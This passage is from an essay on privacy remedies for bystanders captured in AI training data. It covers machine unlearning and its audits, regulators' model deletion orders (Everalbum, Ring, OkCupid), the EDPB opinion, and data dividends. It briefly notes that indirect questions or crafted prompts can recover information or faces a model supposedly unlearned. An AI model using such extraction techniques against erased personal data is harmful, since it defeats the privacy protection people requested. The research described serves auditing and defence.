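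Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested such methods on a small image classifier. They set aside 4,500 photographs as candidates for removal. In each run they trained a model on the rest of the data and half of the candidates, applied the unlearning method to that half, and then tried to tell from the finished model which candidates it had trained on. If unlearning works, these guesses should be right about half the time. They used the number of correct guesses to calculate the smallest ε the method could have.

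The smallest possible ε was around 80 for gradient ascent and for continued training, and 142.5 for the one-step method. The one-step method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the proof assumes a loss with a simpler shape than that of a neural network. With text from Shakespeare's plays, the figures were much lower, at 0.17 for gradient ascent and 16 for continued training.

An ε of 80 amounts to no guarantee. However, it describes the removal of thousands of pictures together, so it does not mean that each picture was easy to detect. The testers also knew the model's starting weights and the order of its training data, which an outsider would not. Two methods that add carefully measured noise to the weights, and whose guarantees do hold for neural networks, passed the audit. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because one of them also passed at settings so loose that they guaranteed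 almost nothing.

*The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that after pictures are removed from an image classifier, it can still recognise slightly altered copies of them better than a retrained model would. Gradient ascent sometimes made the model worse on these copies than a retrained one. The remaining recognition is a particular problem for street footage, where a car takes several frames of the same person. A company might remove the frame that the woman complained about and leave a model that still recognises the next frame better than a retrained one would.

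Removed information can also come back. In experiments with networks that had learned logical rules, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that an erased rule could re-emerge after further training on unrelated ones, possibly because erasure often moves the weights only a short distance and later training easily pushes them back. If this also happens in larger models, a company that updates its model every month could undo a removal without noticing. In language models, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that indirect questions, which require combining several facts, often recovered supposedly unlearned information more easily than direct ones. The man on the call could therefore ask the model about himself, get no answer, and wrongly conclude that his words were gone.

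Removing a person's pictures is also a different task from removing the person's face. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) makes this distinction for face recognition, where the aim is to stop the software from verifying the person, whichever pictures it learned from. The newspaper seller would want something similar from a generator that draws him. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026) reports that tests of image generators have found such removals are often superficial, because a carefully written prompt can bring the face back. Some methods replace the face with noise or an average face, but *SUGAR* (2025) warns that outsiders can still detect the link between the removed person and the replacement. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) is more hopeful, presenting a face-erasure method that resisted attack nearly as well as retraining.

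Unlearning can also harm the people whose data stays in the model. Someone who has the versions from before and after a removal can compare them, and *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that this makes it easier to detect whose data the company kept. Cianfarani and Cohen describe an experiment in which researchers removed the training examples that were easiest to detect, and other examples then became easier to detect.

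Many of these methods also need the person's picture, so they won't work if the company deletes the footage too early. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), the GDPR allows a company to keep data for a while to unlearn them. The paper also develops a method that works after the pictures have been deleted, though it still needs everybody else's data. A company that destroys all its footage after training protects people well, but it can no longer retrain the model to leave one of them out.

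### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that even perfect unlearning would not do what lawmakers and companies often expect. They distinguish removal, which takes the influence of particular training data out of a model, from suppression, which stops the model from producing certain outputs. People use "unlearning" for both, although neither guarantees the other.

Suppression leaves the data's influence in the weights, and a user may find a way around it. Removal does not control what the model produces, because the model also generalises from other data. A model retrained without a phone number could still produce it from what it has learned about phone numbers. It could also combine facts a user supplies about a person with patterns from similar people and correctly guess that the person has an illness. Both techniques can unintentionally change other parts of the model,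 and neither controls what people do with the outputs. The researchers doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance.

Their argument is strongest against the idea that unlearning makes a model safe to use. It matters less to the woman on the crossing, who wants the company to stop using her picture and does not mind if the generator draws somebody in a similar coat. Bogen and colleagues accept that when the complaint is about missing consent, removal may be enough and suppression may be irrelevant. Suppression does matter to the newspaper seller. If a developer removes one website's copy of his portrait and leaves hundreds of others, it has nominally honoured his request, but the generator will still draw him.

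Deciding what to remove is also a problem. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request should cover only pictures of the person alone, or also family photographs and pictures with the person in the background. A bystander is nearly always in the background, so a narrow rule would leave her with no right. A broad rule affects other people in the picture, who may want to keep it. In street footage those people rarely care, and the company can delete the whole frame.

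### Finding the frames

All this assumes the company knows which frames show the woman. It usually doesn't, and under Article 11 it does not have to collect extra information just to identify her.

The obvious way to find a bystander's pictures in the archive is a face search, which would compare a photograph she sends with every face there. She would have to give the company a scan of her face, which she doesn't want any company to hold. The software must also measure everybody else's face. Face measurements used to identify someone are sensitive data under the GDPR, and she can consent only to the use of her own.

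Searches also produce false matches. Suppose the archive holds 10 million faces and the software wrongly matches one in 100,000. The search would return about 100 strangers as well as her. If the company sent her the results to check, it would show her where those people had been. It could delete all the matches without anyone looking at them, with almost no effect on its model, but it would still have built a tool that can find anyone in the archive. A careful company could delete the measurements immediately after the search, as Facebook did with Zellmer's.

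Blurring protects her from such searches, but it also stops her from using them. Software could search for her clothes and build instead, but she would need to remember what she was wearing.

Searching by place and time avoids biometric data. The company does not have to work out which figure is hers, because it can delete every frame from that crossing between 8:40 and 8:45. The other people in those frames lose nothing, and the company loses a few pictures among millions. This works well for the commuter, who takes the same route every weekday and can describe it in a sentence, but badly for somebody who doesn't know when a car passed.

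Removing one person from a trained model requires the company to record where each training picture came from. Bogen and colleagues note that developers tend not to organise training examples this way. A company that strips the place and time from its training pictures for privacy can't later use those details to find a person's pictures. It could keep the details in a separate, locked file, but this makes the pictures easier to connect with somebody.

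The man on the call is easier to find because a transcript belongs to a particular meeting and customer. He has to know who the customer was, but he doesn't need to provide a voiceprint.

### Filters, the next model and blurring

Given these difficulties, a company may prefer to leave its current model alone and do something simpler.

| | Output filter | Leaving frames out of the next training run | Blurring at capture |
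|---|---|---|---|
| What the bystander must do | Provide a picture of their face | Help to find the frames | Nothing |
| What it changes | What users get from the model | Later models | Later recordings |
| What it leaves | The weights, and a stored copy of the face | Models already in use | Clothes, build, place, and faces that the software misses |

An output filter blocks a generator's output if it matches something on a list. To block the newspaper seller's portrait, the developer has to keep a copy or a description of his face for as long as the filter runs. The seller may well accept this, since his face is already in the weights. A filter also fails if the developer publishes the weights, because people can then run the model without it. It does nothing for the woman, because the model never draws her.

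Hiding information without deleting it has a legal precedent. Bogen and colleagues compare filters to a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice required Google to remove links from searches for a person's name in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. With both search results and generated pictures, the harm comes from what users see. The comparison does not help somebody who objects to the training itself.

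Leaving her frames out of the next training run adds almost no expense, because the company was going to train a new model anyway. This is the realistic way to remove most bystanders from a model. It takes effect late, and the old model may stay in use for years, especially if other people have downloaded it. It also works only if the company trains the new model from scratch. Developers often continue training the previous model instead, in which case the new model keeps whatever the old one learned from her. The company also cannot keep out new pictures of her the next time a car passes unless it can recognise her.

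Blurring faces at capture is the only one of these measures that protects people who never learn they were recorded, and it barely reduces the performance of most street models. It does not help people in older pictures, and it does little for the newspaper seller, whose stall identifies him. To protect him, the company would need to blur whole figures or leave his corner out.

### What regulators ask for

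The EDPB treats unlearning as something companies may offer. Its 2024 opinion on AI models lists measures that can help a company pass the balancing test for legitimate interest. One is to honour deletion requests even when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies. Another is to let people report that a model has memorised or reproduced their data, and explain how to repeat the result, so that the company can check the claim and try unlearning techniques. For models already in use, the opinion mentions output filters and techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training.

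These suggestions suit the newspaper seller, who can send the company the caption that produces his face. The woman has no such evidence, so she would benefit more from being able to request deletion without giving legal grounds, provided she can identify the frames she appears in.

A regulator can go further if the company broke the law. It can order the company to erase the data it used unlawfully, taking into account whether retraining could fix the problem. In extreme cases, it can order the company to delete the model. The EDPB asks regulators to consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether a measure is technically and financially feasible. Considering feasibility favours companies with huge models, since retraining costs them most. One person's few frames would rarely justify that cost, although a regulator could reasonably ask why the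 company had not prepared for deletion requests before training.

A company might instead reply that its model is anonymous, so there is nothing to remove. Jambert and De Cicco (2025), two EDPB staff members, warn in their presentation *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* that "the bar is high" for this claim.

It is also hard to check whether a company has unlearned anything. Comparing the old and new weights proves little, because even two training runs on the same data give different weights. Sarmasarkar and colleagues had to train and unlearn dozens of models for their audit, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large generator. They also mention having people mark their data beforehand, but a dishonest company can cheat on that test. The best evidence is probably the company's own record of which files it deleted and when it retrained.

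No company seems to have publicly reported changing a trained model because a bystander asked. Cianfarani and Cohen say current unlearning methods are not yet suitable for large-scale use. The procedures that Apple and Waymo offer to people without accounts cover recordings, and neither company explains how someone could ask to be removed from a model's weights.

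## Orders to delete a whole model

Deleting a whole model removes anything it learned from footage of a bystander, such as a woman filmed on a crossing, without anyone having to find the frames she appears in. An order to do this is called a model deletion order, or algorithmic disgorgement, after an older remedy in which a wrongdoer gives up the profits of the wrong.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has done the most to develop orders to delete whole models. According to Mintz (2024), Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter justified these orders by arguing that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they develop with it. A company that had to delete only the data would keep its model and lose very little.

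This reasoning depends on how the company got the data, so the woman would not have to show that the model keeps anything of her.

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. The order covered any algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from the data, as quoted in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

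### Everalbum

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. In February 2017 it added a feature called Friends, which grouped users' photos by the faces in them and let users tag people by name. The FTC alleged that Everalbum turned face recognition on by default. From July 2018 the company told users it would not apply face recognition unless they chose it, but users outside Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU could not turn it off until April 2019.

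Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with faces from public datasets to make four training sets. It used one of these sets to develop the technology behind Friends and the face recognition it sold to businesses. It had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it deleted none of them until at least October 2019.

The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the settlement became final in May 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines:

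- Within 30 days, Everalbum had to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, it had to destroy all face embeddings (strings of numbers computed from a face) from the photos of users who had not expressly consented to them.
- Also within 90 days, it had to destroy every model or algorithm that it had developed "in whole or in part" with images of faces or other biometric information from Ever's users.

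For each step, the company had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Read literally, the rule on models would cover a model trained on ten million public pictures and a single photo from Ever. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who welcomed the change because the FTC had previously let companies keep technology that got much of its value from "ill-gotten data".

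Many of the people in Ever's photos were presumably users' friends and relatives who had never opened the app. The order covered images of any identifiable person in a user's photos, so Everalbum also had to delete the models built on these people's faces. But the order required consent only from the user. If a user agreed, Everalbum could measure these people's faces and train on them again without asking them.

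The company survived the loss of its models. It had already closed the app in September 2020, and it later renamed itself Paravision. In its 2022 compliance report, Paravision confirmed the deletions and said that it sold face recognition technology to businesses and governments. It trained this technology on public datasets, pictures of employees who had agreed in writing, and images from foreign suppliers whose contracts required them to get consent. Public datasets can include people who never consented, as IBM's collection of Flickr photographs did.

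### Ring and Alexa

Amazon's Ring makes doorbells and security cameras that record visitors and passers-by as well as customers. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), the FTC alleged that before September 2017 Ring let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, watch every customer's videos. Some of these workers labelled people and objects in the videos to train algorithms.

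The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required Ring to destroy the models it developed from these labelled videos, but with more exceptions than in Everalbum's case. It covered only models that Ring could reasonably identify as coming from the videos. Ring could also keep a model if destroying it was "technically infeasible", provided its chief executive swore to this and explained why.

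Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, recorded children who spoke to it at home. The government alleged that Amazon kept the recordings longer than necessary and failed to delete them when parents asked. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) bars Amazon from using deleted recordings to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models, inferences and any service that the data improved. But the same clause lets Amazon keep using every data product it had already made.

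| | Everalbum | Ring | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Destroy within 90 days | Destroy within 90 days, unless technically infeasible | Amazon may keep them |
| Payment | None | $5.8 million | $25 million |
| Whose consent or request counts | The app's user | The account holder, or someone the holder authorised | The person who asks for deletion, or a child's parent |

None of these orders gives a bystander a say. The Ring order does not cover clips that a customer has made public. According to the FTC's complaint, in early 2018 Ring had limited its research to clips that customers posted on its Neighbors app and footage from staff, friends and relatives who had agreed in writing. A postman in a clip that a customer posted on Neighbors would therefore get no protection from the order.

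### The remedy in 2025 and 2026

In December 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models over its use of face recognition on shoppers, and Mintz expected more such orders. But in July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders for any that unduly burden AI innovation (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FTC has since set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. That order restricted what Rytr could sell but did not require it to delete a model.

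A case in March 2026 was much closer to Everalbum's. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos, with location and demographic data, to the face recognition company Clarifai, which OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow. OkCupid's founders were investors in Clarifai. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and its parent company from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but contains no deletion clause. On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although all options remained open (Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*).

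Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them survive. It also describes the case as the first privacy action under Andrew Ferguson, FTC chair since January 2025, to rely on the agency's general power over unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC has not formally given up ordering model deletion, but it seems to have stopped doing so in such cases.

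### Three European scenarios

European regulators seem to have rarely used their power to order a company to erase a model, and no order that destroyed a trained model is widely known. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB also considered what happens to an unlawfully trained model if nobody orders its destruction. One example would be a model that a mapping firm trained on its street pictures without a legal ground.

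If the firm that trained a model also runs it, and the model retains personal data, a regulator's order to delete the unlawfully used data bars the firm from continuing to use those data through the model. Without such an order, whether the firm can continue depends on the case, including whether training and running the model serve separate purposes. If the firm relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test.

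If a model retains personal data and a company other than its developer runs it, that company has to check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The company should ask where the data came from, and it has to take into account any ruling by a court or regulator against the developer. The check has to be more thorough if the model poses a greater risk to the people in the data. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not treat this declaration as conclusive.

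If a firm trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone runs it, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. The same holds for anyone who buys the model from the firm. The GDPR would still cover any new personal data that the firm or the buyer collects while using it.

The last scenario is the most likely one for a pedestrian detector. The firm could film a city without telling anyone, train the detector, destroy the footage and show that nobody can extract personal data from the model. A regulator could fine the firm for the filming and the training, but the firm could keep selling the detector. Developers are therefore safest from deletion orders when their models retain the least about each person, and these are also the models whose training data includes the most bystanders.

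In its opinion, the EDPB says that regulators keep their powers over the original training even when the model is anonymous, and it lists erasing the model among those powers. A regulator might therefore still order the firm to delete the detector because of how the firm trained it, but would have to explain why this was proportionate for a model that contains nobody's data.

The American orders did not raise this problem, because they depended on how a model was made. Everalbum could not have kept its models by showing that nobody could extract a face from them.

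### A model trained on millions of passers-by

Suppose the firm trained its detector on 20 million frames and had a legal ground for all of them except 200,000 from one city. An order worded like Everalbum's would require it to delete the whole model because of 1% of the data. The firm could instead retrain once without those frames, or use machine unlearning if it had a reliable method. Either would give the people of that city what they could reasonably ask for. If all 20 million frames were unlawful, the firm would have nothing left to retrain on, and the case for deletion would be much stronger.

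The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend makes a similar point in *The Deletion Remedy*. He accepts that deletion can deter companies and stop continuing harm, but objects that it can be grossly disproportionate when ordered without regard to how much the unlawful data contributed to the model. He argues that courts should consider how culpable the company was, who would suffer from the deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

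The EDPB similarly says regulators should order the erasure of a whole dataset or model only if erasing the unlawful part is impossible and the order would be proportionate.

Supporters of deletion can reply that a rule based on proportions deters companies too little. If the worst outcome is one more training run, a company might as well film first and see whether anybody complains. This argument is persuasive for bystanders, because each loses so little that few would ever sue. A large fine could also deter companies, but The Next Web points out that the FTC could not impose one for OkCupid's type of violation. European regulators can impose fines, so they have less need to order models deleted.

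Deletion might not deter the largest companies either. LexBlog argues that they could probably absorb the loss of a model or two, collect new data and rebuild within days or weeks, while smaller competitors could not. The largest models now cost far more to train than LexBlog assumed, so the argument is less true of them, but it is plausible for a pedestrian detector. The firm would send its cars out again, and with a proper notice on their doors it could lawfully film the same woman on the same crossing.

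Deleting a model may hurt its users more than the company. Ever's users lost nothing, because the app had already closed. But if a carmaker had to remove its pedestrian detector within 90 days without a replacement ready, this would put people at risk, including the pedestrians whose pictures the carmaker had misused. A regulator could avoid this by letting the old model run until a lawful one passed its safety tests. A tool that removes strangers from holiday photos would not need such a delay.

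Many models have also been copied or used to make new ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an order against the developer does not remove them from other people's computers. A developer could also use a model it has been ordered to delete to label new pictures, then train another model on those labels. It is not clear that the Everalbum wording would cover the second model. Lee (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, the other article in Jotwell's review, concludes that the remedy is often inappropriate. She argues that many companies share in building and using an AI system, so deletion can hurt those who did nothing wrong without affecting those at fault.

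Lee distinguishes between deleting a model because of how the company got its data and deleting it because of what the model does. Most street models could face only a complaint about the data, since they do pedestrians little harm. A face recognition model that can pick strangers out of a crowd could face both complaints, as could a voice generator that imitates a man without his consent. Deletion suits these models best, and the imitated man has the strongest reason to want it.

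A bystander cannot order a company to delete a model. In Europe, he can ask for his own data to be deleted and complain to a regulator, which then decides whether to act against the model. In the United States, the FTC negotiates its settlements with the company and then invites public comments. The Everalbum settlement drew only three, according to Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data*. A bystander can also sue and ask the court for an order, but judges may decline to require one. In the Clearview AI case, an appeals court refused to require an injunction.

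## Data dividends for people who never signed up

When a regulator orders a company to delete a model, the people the company recorded get no money. A data dividend would let the company keep the model and pay them. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* that the term has no agreed definition, but generally means giving users a share of the profits from a technology that their data helped to train. The woman on the crossing is not a user, so her claim to a share depends on what the share is for.

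### Does walking past a camera count as contributing?

The most familiar reason for paying people is that they worked. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke went further and held that people come to own what they mix their labour with. Some training data comes from work. People who prove to a website that they are human by clicking on every picture of a crossing have labelled those pictures. An annotator who draws a box around a woman on a crossing has done a job and can ask for a decent wage. But the woman did no work for the company, and would have crossed the road even if the car filming her had not been there.

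Supporters of dividends can reply that much valuable data is a by-product of things people do for their own reasons, such as choosing a film. Vincent and colleagues say one advantage of dividends is that, unlike ordinary paid piecework, they could reward this kind of data. But dividends would then pay people for being useful, and usefulness alone seldom earns anyone a share. A café on a busy street makes money because people walk past, but people don't generally think it owes passers-by any of that money.

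Property would be a firmer basis, because the company would have to buy the picture from the woman if she owned it. But the company took the picture with its own camera, and it isn't obvious that anyone can own facts about how she looks. The right of publicity comes closest to ownership of one's appearance, but it rarely covers a picture processed only by a training program.

Unjust enrichment means gaining at someone else's expense in a way that makes it unfair to keep the gain. Suppose a neighbour takes your car while you are abroad, drives paying passengers for a week and returns it with a full tank. You have lost nothing, but he should hand over the fares because you had the right to decide who drove it. A bystander's claim therefore depends on some right that the company ignored. The man on the Otter call can cite wiretap law, and a European filmed without proper notice can cite the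 GDPR. A pedestrian filmed lawfully has much less to rely on.

The argument from fair return holds that people who profit from something many others made possible should give something back, even if those others owned nothing and suffered no wrong. A company needs pictures of pedestrians to build a pedestrian detector, for example, so it owes pedestrians something. The return need not be money, and safer cars may be a fair one. A photo editor that works only on expensive phones gives much less back to the people in its training pictures. Fair return seems to support a payment to the public better than a payment to each bystander, just as a café owes something to the town that brings it customers and pays it through taxes.

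### John Moore's cells

A Californian case tested several of these arguments on a patient's cells. John Moore went to the UCLA Medical Center in 1976 with hairy-cell leukaemia, a rare blood cancer, and his doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had already arranged to use part of the spleen for research. Until 1983 Golde had Moore travel from Seattle to give more blood and tissue, and when Moore asked whether any of it had commercial value, he was told it had none. Golde had meanwhile turned some of Moore's white blood cells into a cell line, a culture that keeps multiplying in the laboratory. The university patented it, and Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a company developing it.

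Moore sued for conversion, which means interfering with someone else's property, and claimed an interest in every product made from his cells. In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the majority of the Supreme Court of California assumed that his account was true but rejected this claim. It reasoned that Moore had not expected to keep his cells after the operation, and that the patented cell line was distinct from those cells and created by the researchers' skill. Conversion also makes innocent people liable, so allowing the claim would have put every laboratory that received a sample at risk of a lawsuit. Moore could still sue Golde for hiding his research and financial interests when asking for Moore's consent.

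An AI developer could borrow most of this reasoning, arguing that a model's weights are distinct from the pictures and that its engineers' skill produced them. The judges also pointed out that the proteins the researchers wanted have the same structure in every human being, "unlike a name or a face". A pedestrian detector likewise learns features from the woman's picture that nearly everyone shares. But a generator that reproduces the newspaper seller's portrait reproduces his face, which the judges contrasted with Moore's proteins, so the precedent is less useful against him.

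Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented, made the best judicial argument for a share. He accepted that the cell line was mainly the researchers' achievement, but he thought it unfair and immoral to leave Moore out when everyone else in the venture was sharing the profits and the line would not have existed without his cells. Pedestrians as a whole could make the same argument, but the woman can't make it on her own because the detector would exist without her.

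Justice Allen Broussard, who dissented in part, thought it decisive that Golde allegedly knew the cells were valuable before the surgeons removed them. He wrote that when researchers discover the value later, the patient has already given up any interest in the cells. If judges applied this reasoning to street pictures, it would favour people filmed by a company that was already planning to train a model. The complaint about change of purpose instead favours people in older pictures, which the company took for a map and later reused for training.

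A third judge, Armand Arabian, joined the majority but mentioned a proposal for the legislature to set a fixed rate of profit sharing between researchers and patients. He liked that it would avoid a market in body parts and pay people whenever their tissue had been taken. This is close to a data dividend, except that a street model draws on millions of people instead of the single donor behind a cell line.

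### The Lacks estate

The family of Henrietta Lacks has got further than Moore did because it has not relied on property rights. In 1951 a surgeon at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore cut tissue from her cervix without her knowledge while she was under anaesthetic for cancer treatment. Lacks, a Black woman on a segregated ward, died that year. Her cells, known as HeLa, kept multiplying, and scientists around the world received them free. Her estate has since sued several companies for unjust enrichment, including Ultragenyx, which uses HeLa cells to make gene therapies.

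Ultragenyx argues that it is the wrong defendant because Johns Hopkins scientists gave the cells away, according to Law360's *Henrietta Lacks' Family Still Seeks Justice For 'Immortal' Cells* (2024). Judge Deborah Boardman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case in *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc* (2024). Under Maryland law, the estate must show that Ultragenyx received a benefit from Lacks, that it knew of the benefit, and that keeping it without paying would be unfair. The estate did not need to show that Lacks still owned the cells, that she had ever dealt with Ultragenyx, or that Ultragenyx had itself done wrong.

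Boardman drew on the *Restatement*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. In one of its examples, a local pharmacy sells its customers' data to a national chain in violation of their privacy rights. The customers can recover what the pharmacy made from the sale, or what the chain made from using the data. By analogy, bystanders seem to have a promising claim when a fleet operator sells their data to a model developer.

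The unjust enrichment argument has three weaknesses. The pharmacy violated a right that its customers already had, and American law seldom gives such a right to people filmed in the street. The customers could also measure the gain, because somebody paid for their data. And Boardman stressed that nobody had trouble tracing the HeLa cells back to Lacks, whereas a picture leaves nothing in the weights that an outsider could trace to the person in it. State laws also differ. Many AI companies are based in California, and Boardman mentions a federal appeals ruling under that state's law that threw out foreign factory workers' unjust enrichment claim against Wal-Mart because they had no prior relationship with the retailer.

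She also separated the benefit from the profits. Ultragenyx's benefit was the cells. Its earnings might help show what the cells were worth, but they were not a second benefit. A bystander who succeeded on this theory could therefore claim the value of her picture, but not automatically a share of the model's revenue.

In the U.S. District Court's *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc* (2025), the judge again refused Ultragenyx's request to end the case early. Other companies have settled. Thermo Fisher did so in 2023, and PBS's *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks estate over use of her cancer cells* (2026) reports that Novartis followed. Viatris settled in March 2026, when the Ultragenyx case was still open, according to Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research* (2026). The terms are secret, so the settlements don't indicate what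 a fair share would be.

### Who would pay, and who would be paid

Proposals to pay for data mostly began with the users of free websites. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), the economist Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues propose that platforms pay for data as work instead of treating it as a by-product that companies may collect. Unions of data workers would bargain on people's behalf. Such a union has power because its members can stop supplying data, which pedestrians filmed in public could do only by staying indoors.

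In February 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that consumers should share in the wealth created from their data and asked his staff to work out a data dividend, but none became law. Shapiro and Aneja (2018), whom Vincent and colleagues cite, had suggested a more specific plan to take half of what companies earn from Americans' personal data and either pay it to Americans directly or spend it on infrastructure.

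More recent proposals for sharing the earnings of AI depend less on whose data went into the models. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth from AI, but left open how to finance it. In a narrower scheme, the AI search company Perplexity set aside $42.5 million in August 2025 to share with publishers whose articles its products use.

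| Proposal | Who pays | Who is paid | People who never signed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data as labour, 2018 | Platforms | People who supply data | Left out in practice, since they cannot bargain |
| Shapiro and Aneja, 2018 | Companies that earn money from personal data | Americans, or public works | Included, as Americans |
| California, 2019 | Companies that collect consumers' data | Californian consumers | Never settled |
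| Token tax, 2025 | AI companies | Whoever the government chooses | Could be included |
| Perplexity, 2025 | Perplexity | Publishers | Left out |
| Public wealth fund, 2026 | Undecided | American citizens | Included if they are citizens |

The last condition would matter a good deal to the newspaper seller. Nearly all of New York's street vendors are immigrants, and a fund for citizens would pay nothing to those who are not naturalised, no matter how often cameras had filmed them.

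The schemes that include bystanders do so because they pay nearly everybody. None of them identifies a bystander and pays her for her picture.

### Two pictures of the same crossing

If a company can refuse to pay a person because the model would be just as good without her picture, it may never have to pay anyone. The same could be true of each person's picture, even though the model would be useless if all of them were removed.

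Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, use an idea from game theory that avoids this result. The economist Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort by looking at what each participant adds to every possible group of the others. For training data, the Shapley value of picture i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

n is the number of pictures, and V(S) is how well a model does after training on the set of pictures S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out picture i, including the empty set. C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. You work out how much picture i adds on average to sets of each size, then average over the sizes.

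Two pictures of a crossing might be so similar that a model gains 10 points from training on either one or on both. Removing either picture from the pair would then change nothing, so a scheme that pays for each picture based on how much the model loses without it would pay nothing for either.

For the Shapley value of A, there are two sets that leave it out. Adding A to the empty set gains 10, and adding it to the set that contains B gains 0:

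φ_A = (1/2) × [(10 − 0)/1 + (10 − 10)/1] = 5

B also gets 5, and the two shares add up to the full 10.

So "the model would be the same without you" is a poor reason to pay someone nothing. It may be true only because someone else's picture serves the same purpose, and the company could say the same to that person. But the example doesn't show that the woman is owed a worthwhile sum, because each picture's Shapley value shrinks as the number of interchangeable pictures grows. It is 0.01 with 1,000 pictures and 0.0000001 with 100 million.

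The formula also divides only the value of the data. It does not determine how much of the profit should be credited to the data rather than to the engineers and computers, or whether the people in the pictures are owed anything. The company can also reduce A's and B's shares by adding a third equivalent picture, this one of a paid volunteer. Their shares then fall from 5 each to 3.33, although the volunteer's picture does not improve the model.

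Exact calculation is impractical for real training sets, so researchers use estimates. With only 30 pictures, the formula covers 536,870,912 sets for each picture, and each set requires a trained model. Vincent and colleagues estimated a simpler quantity, the change in a model's loss when one example is missing, without retraining the model. When they checked their estimates against retraining, the correlation was 0.93 for a simple statistical model but only 0.24 for a neural network, the kind of model that learns from street pictures.

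They then simulated dividends on ten datasets, including bank records, medical records and product reviews. The results depended heavily on how they converted the estimates into money. One rule gave everyone nearly the same amount. Another paid nothing for examples that made the model worse, and some of its payouts were about twice as unequal as incomes in the United States. Under a third rule, the typical man in a set of income records received 2.5 times as much as the typical woman. Where one person could supply many examples, as with reviews, a flat payment per example also gave much of the money to the few people who supplied the most.

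The people street cameras film most are often outdoor workers, such as newspaper sellers and delivery riders, and many of them are poor. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that a very unequal dividend could still reduce inequality if the people who received the most had low incomes. Paying people for each appearance in street footage would reduce inequality more than paying them for each online review, as long as the camera cars drove through poor districts as often as rich ones.

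### Twenty cents

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year from an image generator and puts 10% into a dividend for everybody in its training pictures:

$100,000,000 ÷ 500,000,000 people = $0.20 each

Sending someone 20 cents probably costs more than 20 cents. To pay each person $50, the company would need $25 billion, or 25 years of its entire revenue.

The company also has to find the people it owes. To pay the woman on the crossing her 20 cents, it would probably have to run a face search of the archive and match the results to names and bank details. It had not been able to identify her before. Paying bystanders accurate individual dividends may therefore require more surveillance than the training did.

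Individual payments can be much larger when the collection is small. Suppose a company fine-tunes a voice model on recorded calls with 50 speakers and earns $1 million from it. A 10% share would give each speaker $2,000, which is worth claiming, and the company can trace the speakers through the customers who made the calls. A speaker whose voice makes up much of the collection could reasonably ask for more than an equal share. People in a small group can also bargain over the form of payment, such as a stake in the company instead of cash, which the settlement with Clearview AI offered.

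### When a neighbour's data will do

A market in which people sell their data for whatever price they will accept would set the amount too low, as *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains. Data about one person often reveal something about others, which economists call an externality because it affects people outside the deal.

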